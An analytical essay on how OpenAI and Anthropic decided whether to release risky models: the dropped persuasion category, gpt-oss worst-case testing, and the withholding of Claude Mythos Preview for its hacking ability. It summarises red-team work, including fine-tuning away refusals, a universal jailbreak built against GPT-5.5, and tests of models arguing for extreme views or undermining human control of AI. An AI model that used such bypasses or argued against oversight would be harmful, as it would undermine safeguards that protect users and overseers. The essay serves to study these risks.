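The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a plausible reason for the change. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than the danger of a chemical attack. However, in the same document OpenAI created a second list, called "research categories", for dangers it could not yet measure rigorously. It moved nuclear weapons there but left persuasion out. This omission is the hardest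 part of the revision to explain, because OpenAI had written in February that it was actively working on better ways to assess persuasion.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, suspected that persuasion failed the last criterion, since a society can usually recover from bad propaganda. He objected that this reasoning fails for a very persuasive model, because it will have persuaded the people who would have to stop it not to. His objection is strong for a model at the critical level of 2023, which can talk almost anyone into anything, but weaker for one at the medium level, where OpenAI had placed its models.

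Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn it would be troubling if companies dropped risks just as their models were getting close to them. OpenAI's treatment of biology counts against that suspicion, because the company kept the category after writing in February that its models were on the cusp of a high rating there. But a biology category restricts a company less, since it can block questions about pathogens and still sell everything else. Persuasion has no subject matter to block, and a model uses the same skill to argue about vaccines as to write a good cover letter. If a model had rated high on persuasion, OpenAI would have struggled to lower the rating without making the product worse. This gave the company a commercial reason to drop the category, though it is also a fair argument that the category was badly designed.

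### The API release

OpenAI released two deep research models through the API on 26 June 2025, according to its pricing for each million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write):

| Model | Price to read | Price to write |
|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | $10 | $40 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | $2 | $8 |

OpenAI's *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* announced the release and described its prices and features, but included no assessment of persuasion. Under the April framework, a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model can require new tests. Even if OpenAI had decided that the API release was such a change, the framework would no longer have required it to test for persuasion.

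OpenAI had argued in February that manipulators would prefer something cheaper and faster. The release removed part of that reassurance, because OpenAI now sold a version that its *o4-mini-deep-research* described as faster and more affordable. The argument about cost was still fairly sound. One developer on OpenAI's forum reported that each question to the o3 model used about a million input tokens and a million output tokens, which comes to $50 at list prices, or $10 with the smaller model. That was heavy use, but even at a tenth of the cost, few propagandists would choose deep research over an ordinary chatbot.

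### Three explanations

OpenAI says the sentence was a drafting error. That fits the quick correction and the API release, which did not wait for any work on persuasion. The error would have to be more than careless wording, since the sentence connected two subjects in a way that made sense. But many people write for a large company, and someone working on safety may have assumed that a delay with an ordinary cause, such as capacity or pricing, was a precaution.

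A less charitable explanation is that the sentence was accurate and OpenAI deleted it because it created an obligation. If the sentence had stayed, reporters could have asked in June what the work on persuasion had found. Both explanations predict a quick correction and a release with no assessment, so these observations do little to distinguish them. But the obligation would have been light, because OpenAI had promised only to reconsider its approach and could have replied in June that it had done so in April.

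OpenAI had published a flattering safety reason for withholding the model, then disowned it, leaving the impression that it had acted for ordinary business reasons. Critics usually accuse AI companies of the opposite, presenting commercial decisions as precautions. The withdrawal suggests that the safety reason was not a pretext, although OpenAI may have disowned it to keep its options open.

The third explanation is that OpenAI still took persuasion seriously but moved it to another part of the company. This explanation concerns April and is compatible with either account of February. If it is right, work on persuasion should have continued outside the framework, and there is some evidence that it did. The February card describes a new refusal behaviour for political persuasion and extra monitoring for influence operations, and the April documents keep the ban on political campaigning. OpenAI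 should also have gone on measuring the risk somewhere, but the API announcement gives no sign of that.

Internal records could show which of the first two explanations is right. An API plan from before 25 February that gave another reason for the delay would support OpenAI, while a message making the release conditional on persuasion work would support its critics. Without either, a drafting error is the slightly more likely explanation, mainly because deep research was no more persuasive than what developers could already buy.

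### Whether the hazard was real

Goldman and Kahn cite research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories they had believed. The result shows that the persuasive ability OpenAI had tested with Reddit posts and games also works on real people. It doesn't show that a chatbot could spread a conspiracy theory equally well, because arguing for the truth may be easier than arguing against it. The claim that a chatbot could swing an election is much larger, and Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Goldman and Kahn that AI's persuasive power in politics was "still a contested issue."

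Later tests bear more directly on OpenAI's decision to rely on rules for its models. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the safety research group FAR.AI, introduced a test of whether a model will try to persuade someone of something harmful when asked. It does not measure whether the attempt succeeds, partly because experiments that try to talk people into terrorism would be unethical. In the follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on plainly harmful subjects. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, including those about mass murder, whereas the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35% of requests on the same subjects.

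GPT-5.1 refused requests about conspiracy theories and undermining human control of AI much less often. It and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20% of them, up from about zero for earlier models. OpenAI's rules seem to stop its models from arguing for violence, but they do far less against conspiracy theories, which are closer to the political manipulation OpenAI had worried about in 2023.

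## Open weights, 2020 to 2025: OpenAI's return to publishing models

In June 2025, while OpenAI was getting deep research ready for its API, it was also preparing to release a language model whose weights anyone could download, a step it could not reverse. That August it published two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first since GPT-2, with a study of the worst that someone could do with the larger one. OpenAI had also studied the misuse of GPT-2, but this time its researchers took the role of an attacker and compared the result with models that rivals had already released.

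### Why OpenAI had kept its weights

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of the weights. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that hardly anyone except big companies could run them, and an API would make them available to smaller businesses. OpenAI could also respond to misuse of an API, for example by cutting off customers who used GPT-3 for spam or harassment, which made it feel "inherently safer" than a release the company could not adjust.

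GPT-3's size explains why OpenAI sold an API, but not why it withheld the weights, since it could have sold access and released the weights too. The model's size also weakens the argument about misuse a little, because few spammers could have run it. The companies that could run it were the ones most worth charging, and OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to one of them, Microsoft, that September. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. But OpenAI had listed revenue first among its reasons for choosing an API, and it could cut off an API customer.

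By 2023 OpenAI was withholding more than weights. Citing both competition and safety, it left GPT-4's size, hardware and training data out of its report on the model. When Vincent asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, why the company had given up its founding promise to share its work, he replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong" (*OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). Sutskever expected that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

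In the same interview, however, Sutskever said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side," so that answer was not mainly a claim that GPT-4 was too dangerous to publish. In a talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he described a future model that could set up a biological research lab on its own, including the paperwork, the rent and the hiring of technicians. He argued that publishing a model at some such level of capability would be irresponsible, but that existing models were not that capable and, for the moment, competition was the reason to keep them closed.

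OpenAI took a similar view in March 2024, when a US government agency asked for comments on open weights. OpenAI (2024) wrote that "even our most capable current models are not rated as especially risky." It still argued for hosting them on safety grounds. With Microsoft, it had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it could not have done this if the hackers had been running their own copies. The company also said that before publishing a model's weights, a developer should test the model on the assumption that malicious users will modify it, a standard OpenAI did not have to meet itself until more than a year later.

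### From "we were wrong" to "the wrong side of history"

On 31 January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek published R1, Altman answered questions on Reddit. Asked about releasing model weights, he replied, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here" (Willison, 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new strategy was not the company's highest priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported that in the same session he predicted OpenAI would have "less of a lead" than in earlier years. He did not mention any new evidence on safety in his reply about weights.

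Two months later OpenAI announced that it would publish a model. Altman promised to test it under the company's Preparedness Framework and to do extra work because people would modify it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). He also looked forward to its use by large companies and governments that preferred to run a model themselves. People in the industry told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek was only part of the reason. They said that business customers wanted the flexibility of open models, and that OpenAI found its closed approach harder to justify as its lead shrank.

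OpenAI then postponed the release twice. In June Altman attributed the delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing," as quoted in Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*. In July, a week before the new launch date, he said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him as writing that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back." The July delay lasted only about three weeks, which was a small setback for OpenAI and therefore only slight evidence that the company was worried.

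OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gave commercial and national reasons for the release as well as a safety case. Companies could keep sensitive data on their own machines, which OpenAI had been testing with partners such as the telecoms company Orange. Small organisations and poorer countries could use a model without paying for access. Open models made in the United States would also help "expand democratic AI rails". OpenAI did not explain this phrase, but it presumably meant that the world should not have to build on Chinese models.

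The larger model scored close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's paid models, on reasoning tests and needed only a single specialised processor. The smaller one could run in 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI still recommended its API to customers who wanted a model that handled images or came with built-in tools. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, noted that the company was keeping its most valuable intellectual property secret.

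### How OpenAI tested the worst case

Developers of open models had usually tested whether a model refused dangerous requests. Those tests are of little use for judging downloadable weights, because users can alter them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, all from OpenAI, therefore tested altered copies of gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They made copies that no longer refused, then trained one to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They assumed a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They also used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match.

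OpenAI's researchers wanted to know whether an altered copy of gpt-oss would reach the "High" level of the Preparedness Framework, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They compared it with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. To find out whether gpt-oss would add to what people could already download, they also compared it with three Chinese open-weight models: a later version of DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

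The biology copy did as follows on OpenAI's four main tests:

| Test | Compared with human experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Better | Worse | About the same as all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | Worse than the experts' most common answers | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
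| Finding mistakes in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered copies performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Overall, an altered gpt-oss was the most capable open model in biology, usually by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing what was possible.

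The comparison was unequal, mostly in ways that made OpenAI's conclusion harder to support. The researchers did not give the rival models the same extra training, and in the main tests those models could not browse the web. An attacker could probably have got better results from them than the researchers did. When the researchers compared the rival models with the ordinary gpt-oss, also without browsing, they found an open model at or near its level on most of the tests.

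The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. The altered copy did slightly better on puzzles from professional security competitions, but the gain was within the margin of error, and the copy stayed 3 percentage points behind o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model could complete an attack unaided. The copies often failed for mundane reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Repeated attempts helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries to reach a 75% success rate on the professional puzzles. That many tries would be feasible for someone searching public code for flaws, but not for an intruder trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

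OpenAI compared the model's hacking results only with those of o3, not with those of other open models. Its measurements therefore support its claim that others already offered the same capabilities in biology, but not in hacking. For hacking, the company relied on the model being too weak to reach the High threshold.

New safeguards contributed little to the case for release. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The researchers suggested that an attacker might not gain much by adding the removed biology data back.

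### What the reviewers could not see

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the method. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. For example, OpenAI added training on finding errors in lab procedures and a test built from procedures not online. It declined to rerun every test with a more elaborate setup because it expected little benefit.

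The most serious criticism was about how OpenAI defined High. METR (2025) asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it considers test results, threats and safeguards together. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what result would have stopped the release. A sceptic would most want to know this because OpenAI had been planning the launch since March.

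The missing criteria also make the comparison with o3 less reassuring. According to METR, o3 was close to High. It beat the experts on three of four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA. One reviewer advised OpenAI to stop using ProtocolQA as a threshold because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it as a unique safety signal. This was probably the right choice, but it made the rating depend heavily on one skill, finding mistakes in lab procedures. Both o3 and the altered gpt-oss did worse than strong experts on the new test, which supports the rating, although that test measures much the same skill.

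METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though it says its conclusions did not change. Reviewers could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the one in the study. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and publishes the result. The start-up could take this dangerous step without any bad intentions, and someone with far less money could then use its model.

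### Whether the comparison justifies the reversal

When OpenAI allowed face edits in DALL-E 2 in 2022, it said its safeguards had improved but published no test results. With gpt-oss, it named the rivals, described the attacker and reported scores, including some unfavourable ones. A company can easily excuse a release by saying that others already offer the same thing, but OpenAI made this claim specific enough that it could be proved wrong. Other researchers can download all four open models and repeat the public tests, which they could not do with a hosted model.

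Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company can do little after it publishes weights. Irreversibility alone would call for a stricter limit on the total danger, but the rivals' releases were irreversible too, so they provided a lasting baseline. If OpenAI had compared gpt-oss only with a hosted service, the owner could have removed the baseline by shutting the service down the next month.

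OpenAI still chose the comparison models. Picking the strongest open ones was reasonable, because a competent attacker would do the same, but the result depended on when the comparison was made. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, and SecureBio found that the altered copy of gpt-oss was generally better. OpenAI added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out partway through the testing, and in its model card it credits their progress for the finding that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art in biology. If OpenAI had published in June, as it first intended, it would have had a weaker argument for releasing much the same model. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed this sequence itself.

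Wallace and colleagues acknowledged the usual objection to judging releases by marginal risk, that many small increases could add up to High. A fixed limit on absolute risk would prevent this, which is another reason for OpenAI to publish its thresholds.

The release did not contradict Sutskever's 2023 warning about danger, which concerned models that could run a laboratory project from start to finish. The altered gpt-oss was worse than experts at spotting mistakes in written instructions. His forecast fared worse, since little more than two years later his own company decided that publishing a capable model was wise. The release also exposed no hidden commercial motive, because Sutskever had already admitted the motive, as OpenAI did when it hid o1's reasoning.

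OpenAI's continued secrecy about GPT-3, like its secrecy about GPT-2's training data, is harder to explain as a safety measure. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it had still not published GPT-3's weights, although anyone could by then download far more capable models. Perhaps OpenAI saw no demand for an outdated model, or worried about what the weights might reveal about its training data. When Vincent asked in 2023 whether OpenAI could say definitively that its training data contained no pirated material, Sutskever did not reply.

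## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026: the decision to withhold and its rival explanations

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss in 2025, no model could break into a simulated computer network unaided. On 7 April 2026, eight months after OpenAI released gpt-oss, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale, largely because it was so good at hacking.

A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw to crash a machine or take control of it. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that Mythos was a leap forward in both skills. It reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

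*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how often Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6, until then Anthropic's best model, could turn flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus had found the flaws, and Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had since repaired them. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also set Mythos to work overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to hack, and Carlini and colleagues attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone.

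### Who got the model, and on what terms

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in important software, instead of selling the model to everyone. The project had eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens the model read and $125 for each million it wrote, five times the price of Opus 4.6.

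Anthropic wrote, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available," but said it eventually wanted customers to be able to use "Mythos-class models at scale." It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which it planned to try on a forthcoming Opus model that posed less risk. A later release of a similar model with working safeguards would therefore carry out the plan Anthropic had announced. OpenAI had set no such condition when it withheld GPT-2 in February 2019. Anthropic's condition was loose, though, because it did not say how reliably the safeguards had to work and named no outsider to judge whether they were good enough.

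Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." The company had assessed the dangers that the policy covers, such as chemical and biological weapons and models that pursue goals of their own, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. So Anthropic could have sold Mythos without breaking its own rules. Withholding it anyway is some evidence of sincerity. But a voluntary decision also leaves more room for other motives, and the company could reverse it without showing that the model had met any written threshold.

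### Danger

The case for believing Anthropic depends on how long repairs take. A flaw stays dangerous until the software's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix. By 7 April, makers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found. If Anthropic had released the model to the public that day, attackers could have used it to look for the same flaws while nearly all were still unrepaired. Carlini and colleagues expected powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the end, as earlier automatic testing tools had, but they thought the transition might be "tumultuous".

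Anthropic had already caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool against roughly 30 organisations, according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026).

EFF's objection to how OpenAI borrowed the idea of responsible disclosure for GPT-2 does not apply to Mythos, because manufacturers can repair flaws in their software, and Anthropic gave several of them the model first.

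### Computing power

Twelve days before the announcement, Nolan reported that Anthropic had accidentally left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible. In one of them, a draft post about the new model, Anthropic warned of the risk from hackers and planned to give defenders access first, as it later did. But Anthropic also called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

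Anthropic was short of servers at the time. The Information's *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch* reported that the company's annualised sales had more than doubled in two months, to $19 billion, and that its products had become less reliable because capacity could not keep up with demand. On this account, Anthropic could not have sold Mythos widely in April even if it had not been worried about hackers, and it presented a lack of capacity as a choice made for safety.

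Of the three less flattering explanations, this one has the best documentary support, because Anthropic wrote about the cost of running the model before anyone had questioned its motives. In the April announcement, it gave safeguards as the condition for a wider release and did not mention this cost. In the system card, it wrote that the decision was "largely" due to the model's hacking ability, which leaves room for a second reason without naming one.

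Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given safety as the reason, though his word alone is weak evidence. In October 2026 he said that the company had held Mythos back for four months for safety (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). Only two months separated the announcement from the release of Claude Fable 5 in June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), so he was presumably counting from late February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos. He has also said that withholding the model hurt the company commercially, which would be true only if Anthropic had enough computing power to sell more access to it than it did.

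The terms of access are better evidence that a shortage of servers was not the only reason. Anthropic limited participants to cybersecurity work. A company that merely lacked servers could have raised the price or started a waiting list, and would have had no reason to care whether customers used the model to secure a browser or to draft contracts. The $100 million in credits is weaker evidence than it seems, because it equals about two days of Anthropic's sales at the March rate, which the company could have afforded even while short of servers. Most likely both reasons were real, and cost limited how many customers Anthropic could serve while its fear of hackers affected which ones it chose.

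### Publicity

Critics who suspected a stunt could point to GPT-2. In both cases, a developer announced a frightening model, reported results that outsiders could not reproduce, and received worldwide coverage. The commercial stakes were higher this time. The Decoder expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to time their strongest models to suit stock-market listings planned for later in the year. Nolan also found plans in the leaked files for a retreat at an English country manor, where European chief executives would try out unreleased Claude abilities. Executives who believed the warning that a model could break into almost anything would also have a reason to want it for their own protection.

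But Anthropic ran a greater risk of being caught exaggerating than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI had briefed journalists, whereas Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, many with security teams able to assess its abilities. They could have exposed a false claim within weeks. Some partners had a commercial interest, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, but their engineers would still have noticed if the model performed poorly.

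Anthropic also made some of its claims checkable later. For many flaws it could not yet describe publicly, it published a hash, a short code computed from a document that no longer matches if the document is edited. It promised to release the documents within 135 days of telling the software's maker, so that readers could confirm what it had known in April. Readers could check one example immediately. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, looked up the OpenBSD repair and found a fix from March among lines written 27 years earlier.

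### Copying

Anthropic may also have wanted to protect Mythos from distillation, in which another company copies a model by training its own on the model's output. AIChief reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun working together to identify companies that did this to their models. Fifty known organisations, working under contract on one kind of task, are much easier to watch than a general market in which anyone with an account can collect the output. A restricted release also gives large corporate customers something that smaller ones can't buy. The software engineer David Crawshaw called the safety reason "marketing cover" for this arrangement, and predicted that by the time the public could use Mythos, there would be a newer model only for enterprises.

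It is plausible that Anthropic withheld Mythos to prevent copying, but there is less evidence for this explanation than for a shortage of servers. The published accounts of the leaked draft mention hackers and cost as reasons for a slow release, but not copying. Anthropic had also kept selling its previous best models to the public while complaining that Chinese firms copied them. Preventing copying is also hard to separate from the safety motive, because a copy of Mythos without safeguards would be the sort of tool that Anthropic said it feared.

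### What each explanation predicted

In April the four explanations led to different expectations about a later release.

| Explanation | When Anthropic would release more widely | What the release would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | When safeguards work, or defenders have had time to make repairs | The public cannot use the model for hacking, but vetted defenders can |
| Computing power | When the model is cheaper to run or new servers arrive | A lower price or tight usage limits, and no special block on hacking |
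| Publicity | At a commercially useful moment, such as a flotation | Much the same model, with safeguards that are easy to get around |
| Copying | When a newer model is ready for large customers, or defences against copying work | Hidden reasoning, and checks for customers who collect output in bulk |

The rival explanations predict some of the same outcomes, which limits how much any release could prove. Releasing a cheaper model with strong safeguards would be consistent both with the original being dangerous and with Anthropic being short of servers. Even a company that had invented the danger might build good safeguards because it had promised them in public. A release with no serious block on hacking would have been the most informative outcome, because Anthropic had said in advance that it would not do that.

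### Could cheaper models find the same flaws?

None of these explanations settles whether Mythos was as dangerous as claimed. That depended largely on whether models already on sale could do what Mythos did.

Within two days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort published a test of this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws, so he had a commercial interest in the answer. He took a flaw that Anthropic had showcased in the FreeBSD operating system, extracted the short piece of code that contained it, and told eight small or cheap models what the code was for. All eight recognised the flaw, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which cost $0.11 per million tokens.

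The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only gpt-oss-120b worked it out in full, and a model that had done well on FreeBSD classified the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort concluded that ability in security is "jagged", meaning that no model is best at everything and larger models do not always outperform smaller ones.

A reader then found that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw when given the repaired FreeBSD code. A model that calls all code faulty would have scored perfectly in the first test. Fort followed up by running six models three times each on the repaired code, and published the results on 9 April. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time, and three of the six raised a false alarm every time. He argued that the system around a model matters because it has to filter out such mistakes. That is a fair point about security products, but the false alarms also make the first test's eight out of eight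 much less impressive than it had sounded.

Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, objected that Fort had shown the models where to look. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), researchers gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw, which was closer to what Anthropic had done with Mythos. Each model had eight tries at each flaw, for 80 attempts in all. A model identified the faulty code as its main finding in only three of them, and none gave a complete explanation. Semgrep argued that discovering a flaw is far harder than confirming one someone else has found.

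Semgrep's results do support Fort on one point, since all three leading commercial models identified the kind of flaw in every attempt when given only the relevant piece of FreeBSD code. Eight tries is also a small number compared with the roughly one thousand runs, costing just under $20,000 in total, in which Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen other problems. A cheaper model that fails eight times might still succeed with enough runs.

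Fort tested something close to this in a follow-up, *System Over Model*, which describes a simple program that shows a cheap model every file in a project, one at a time, and then has it challenge its own findings. On the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised a false alarm about the repaired version in one of 18. Fort then ran the program on all of FreeBSD's core, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic checks. He and his colleagues examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest and reported several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. All the computing for the project cost less than $100.

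This largely answers the complaint about hand-picked code, at least for the easier flaw. Fort did not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way, and the $100 cost leaves out the hours people spent sorting good findings from bad. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an outside researcher, clearbluejar, repeated the experiment on about 50 files with two open-weight models and found the FreeBSD flaw only on a second run, among many false alarms.

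Neither of Fort's studies tested whether a cheap model could build a working exploit. He asked the models how they would attack FreeBSD, and they gave sensible answers, but none proposed the method Mythos had used, and he did not test their alternatives. He wrote that Mythos was almost certainly very capable and that he was disputing only how exclusive its abilities were. Many people who cited him left out that qualification. Anthropic was more worried about exploits than about finding flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, wrote in May that what had "concerned us most" was that Mythos could both exploit flaws and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic had also stressed exploits on the first day, so this was not a retreat after criticism.

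### The evidence by May 2026

The first independent test came from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models", with the clearest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps, and added that models had already been improving fast. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the institute also found that Mythos could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself.

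Anthropic's claim about exploits held up well against the public evidence that the research group Epoch AI later gathered, most of it from before any wider release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests, which mostly measure exploits, and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had argued that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was just as good, but they were often comparing it with an early version of Mythos. The institute's tests of the version that partners received helped to correct this.

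The evidence on finding flaws was mixed. Across 21 large organisations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla judged Mythos to be as good as elite human researchers. But Anthropic was paying for an enormous amount of searching, and Epoch AI could not tell how many of the same flaws older models would have found with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked its code with several AI tools, and Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Willison quoted maintainers who had been receiving many good AI-written bug reports before Anthropic announced Mythos, so other models were finding real flaws too. Epoch AI thought Mythos's advantage lay more in avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious than in finding flaws.

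By the end of May, outsiders therefore had good reason to believe that Mythos could build attacks better than any model on general sale, and weaker reason to believe that it was far better at finding flaws. They could not say how much harm a public release would have done, because the organisations with access were using Mythos for defence and most of the flaws it had found were still secret. The harm would also have depended on how quickly attackers learned to use the model and how quickly companies repaired their software, which tests of the model alone could not measure.

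## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: general release, a government order and the return

Anthropic began selling a public version of Mythos on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing it would withhold the model. In April the company had estimated that a rival would need 6 to 18 months to release anything as good at hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Before the end of April, OpenAI was selling a model that came close.

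### How close GPT-5.5 came

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had tested Mythos, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April. Willison (2026) pointed out the same day that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available.

AISI had the models solve short hacking puzzles and attack two simulated networks. It classed the hardest puzzles as expert tasks. The first network imitates a company's, with about 20 machines. The model starts without any passwords and has to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The second network imitates an industrial control system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported the first results, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later version of Mythos.

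| Model | Expert tasks solved | Complete attacks on the company | Complete attacks on the industrial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | – | – |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 68.6% | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 (3 of 10 in AISI's later account) | None |
| Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.5's lead over the first version of Mythos on the expert tasks is within the margin of error, so the two were about level. The later version of Mythos did better, but ten runs is a small sample. If it and GPT-5.5 were equally good at attacking the company network, and nine of their twenty combined runs succeeded, Mythos would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. Its success against the industrial system, which no model had managed before, makes luck a less likely explanation. No one was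 defending either network.

The phrase "generally available" also needs qualifying, because OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public GPT-5.5 and gave a less restricted version only to vetted defenders. The Decoder reported that AISI took only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

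The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution, or that critics were right to suspect a shortage of computing power. The comparison published three weeks after Anthropic's decision shows that by May withholding Mythos protected less than Anthropic had expected, at least against attackers who could get past OpenAI's safeguards. But it can't show that the caution was unnecessary, because no other model had completed the attack on the simulated company when Anthropic made its decision.

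At the launch on 9 June, Anthropic said it was releasing Mythos because its own safeguards were now good enough. It could have cited GPT-5.5 instead, much as OpenAI had pointed to Chinese models when it published gpt-oss.

### What the public got

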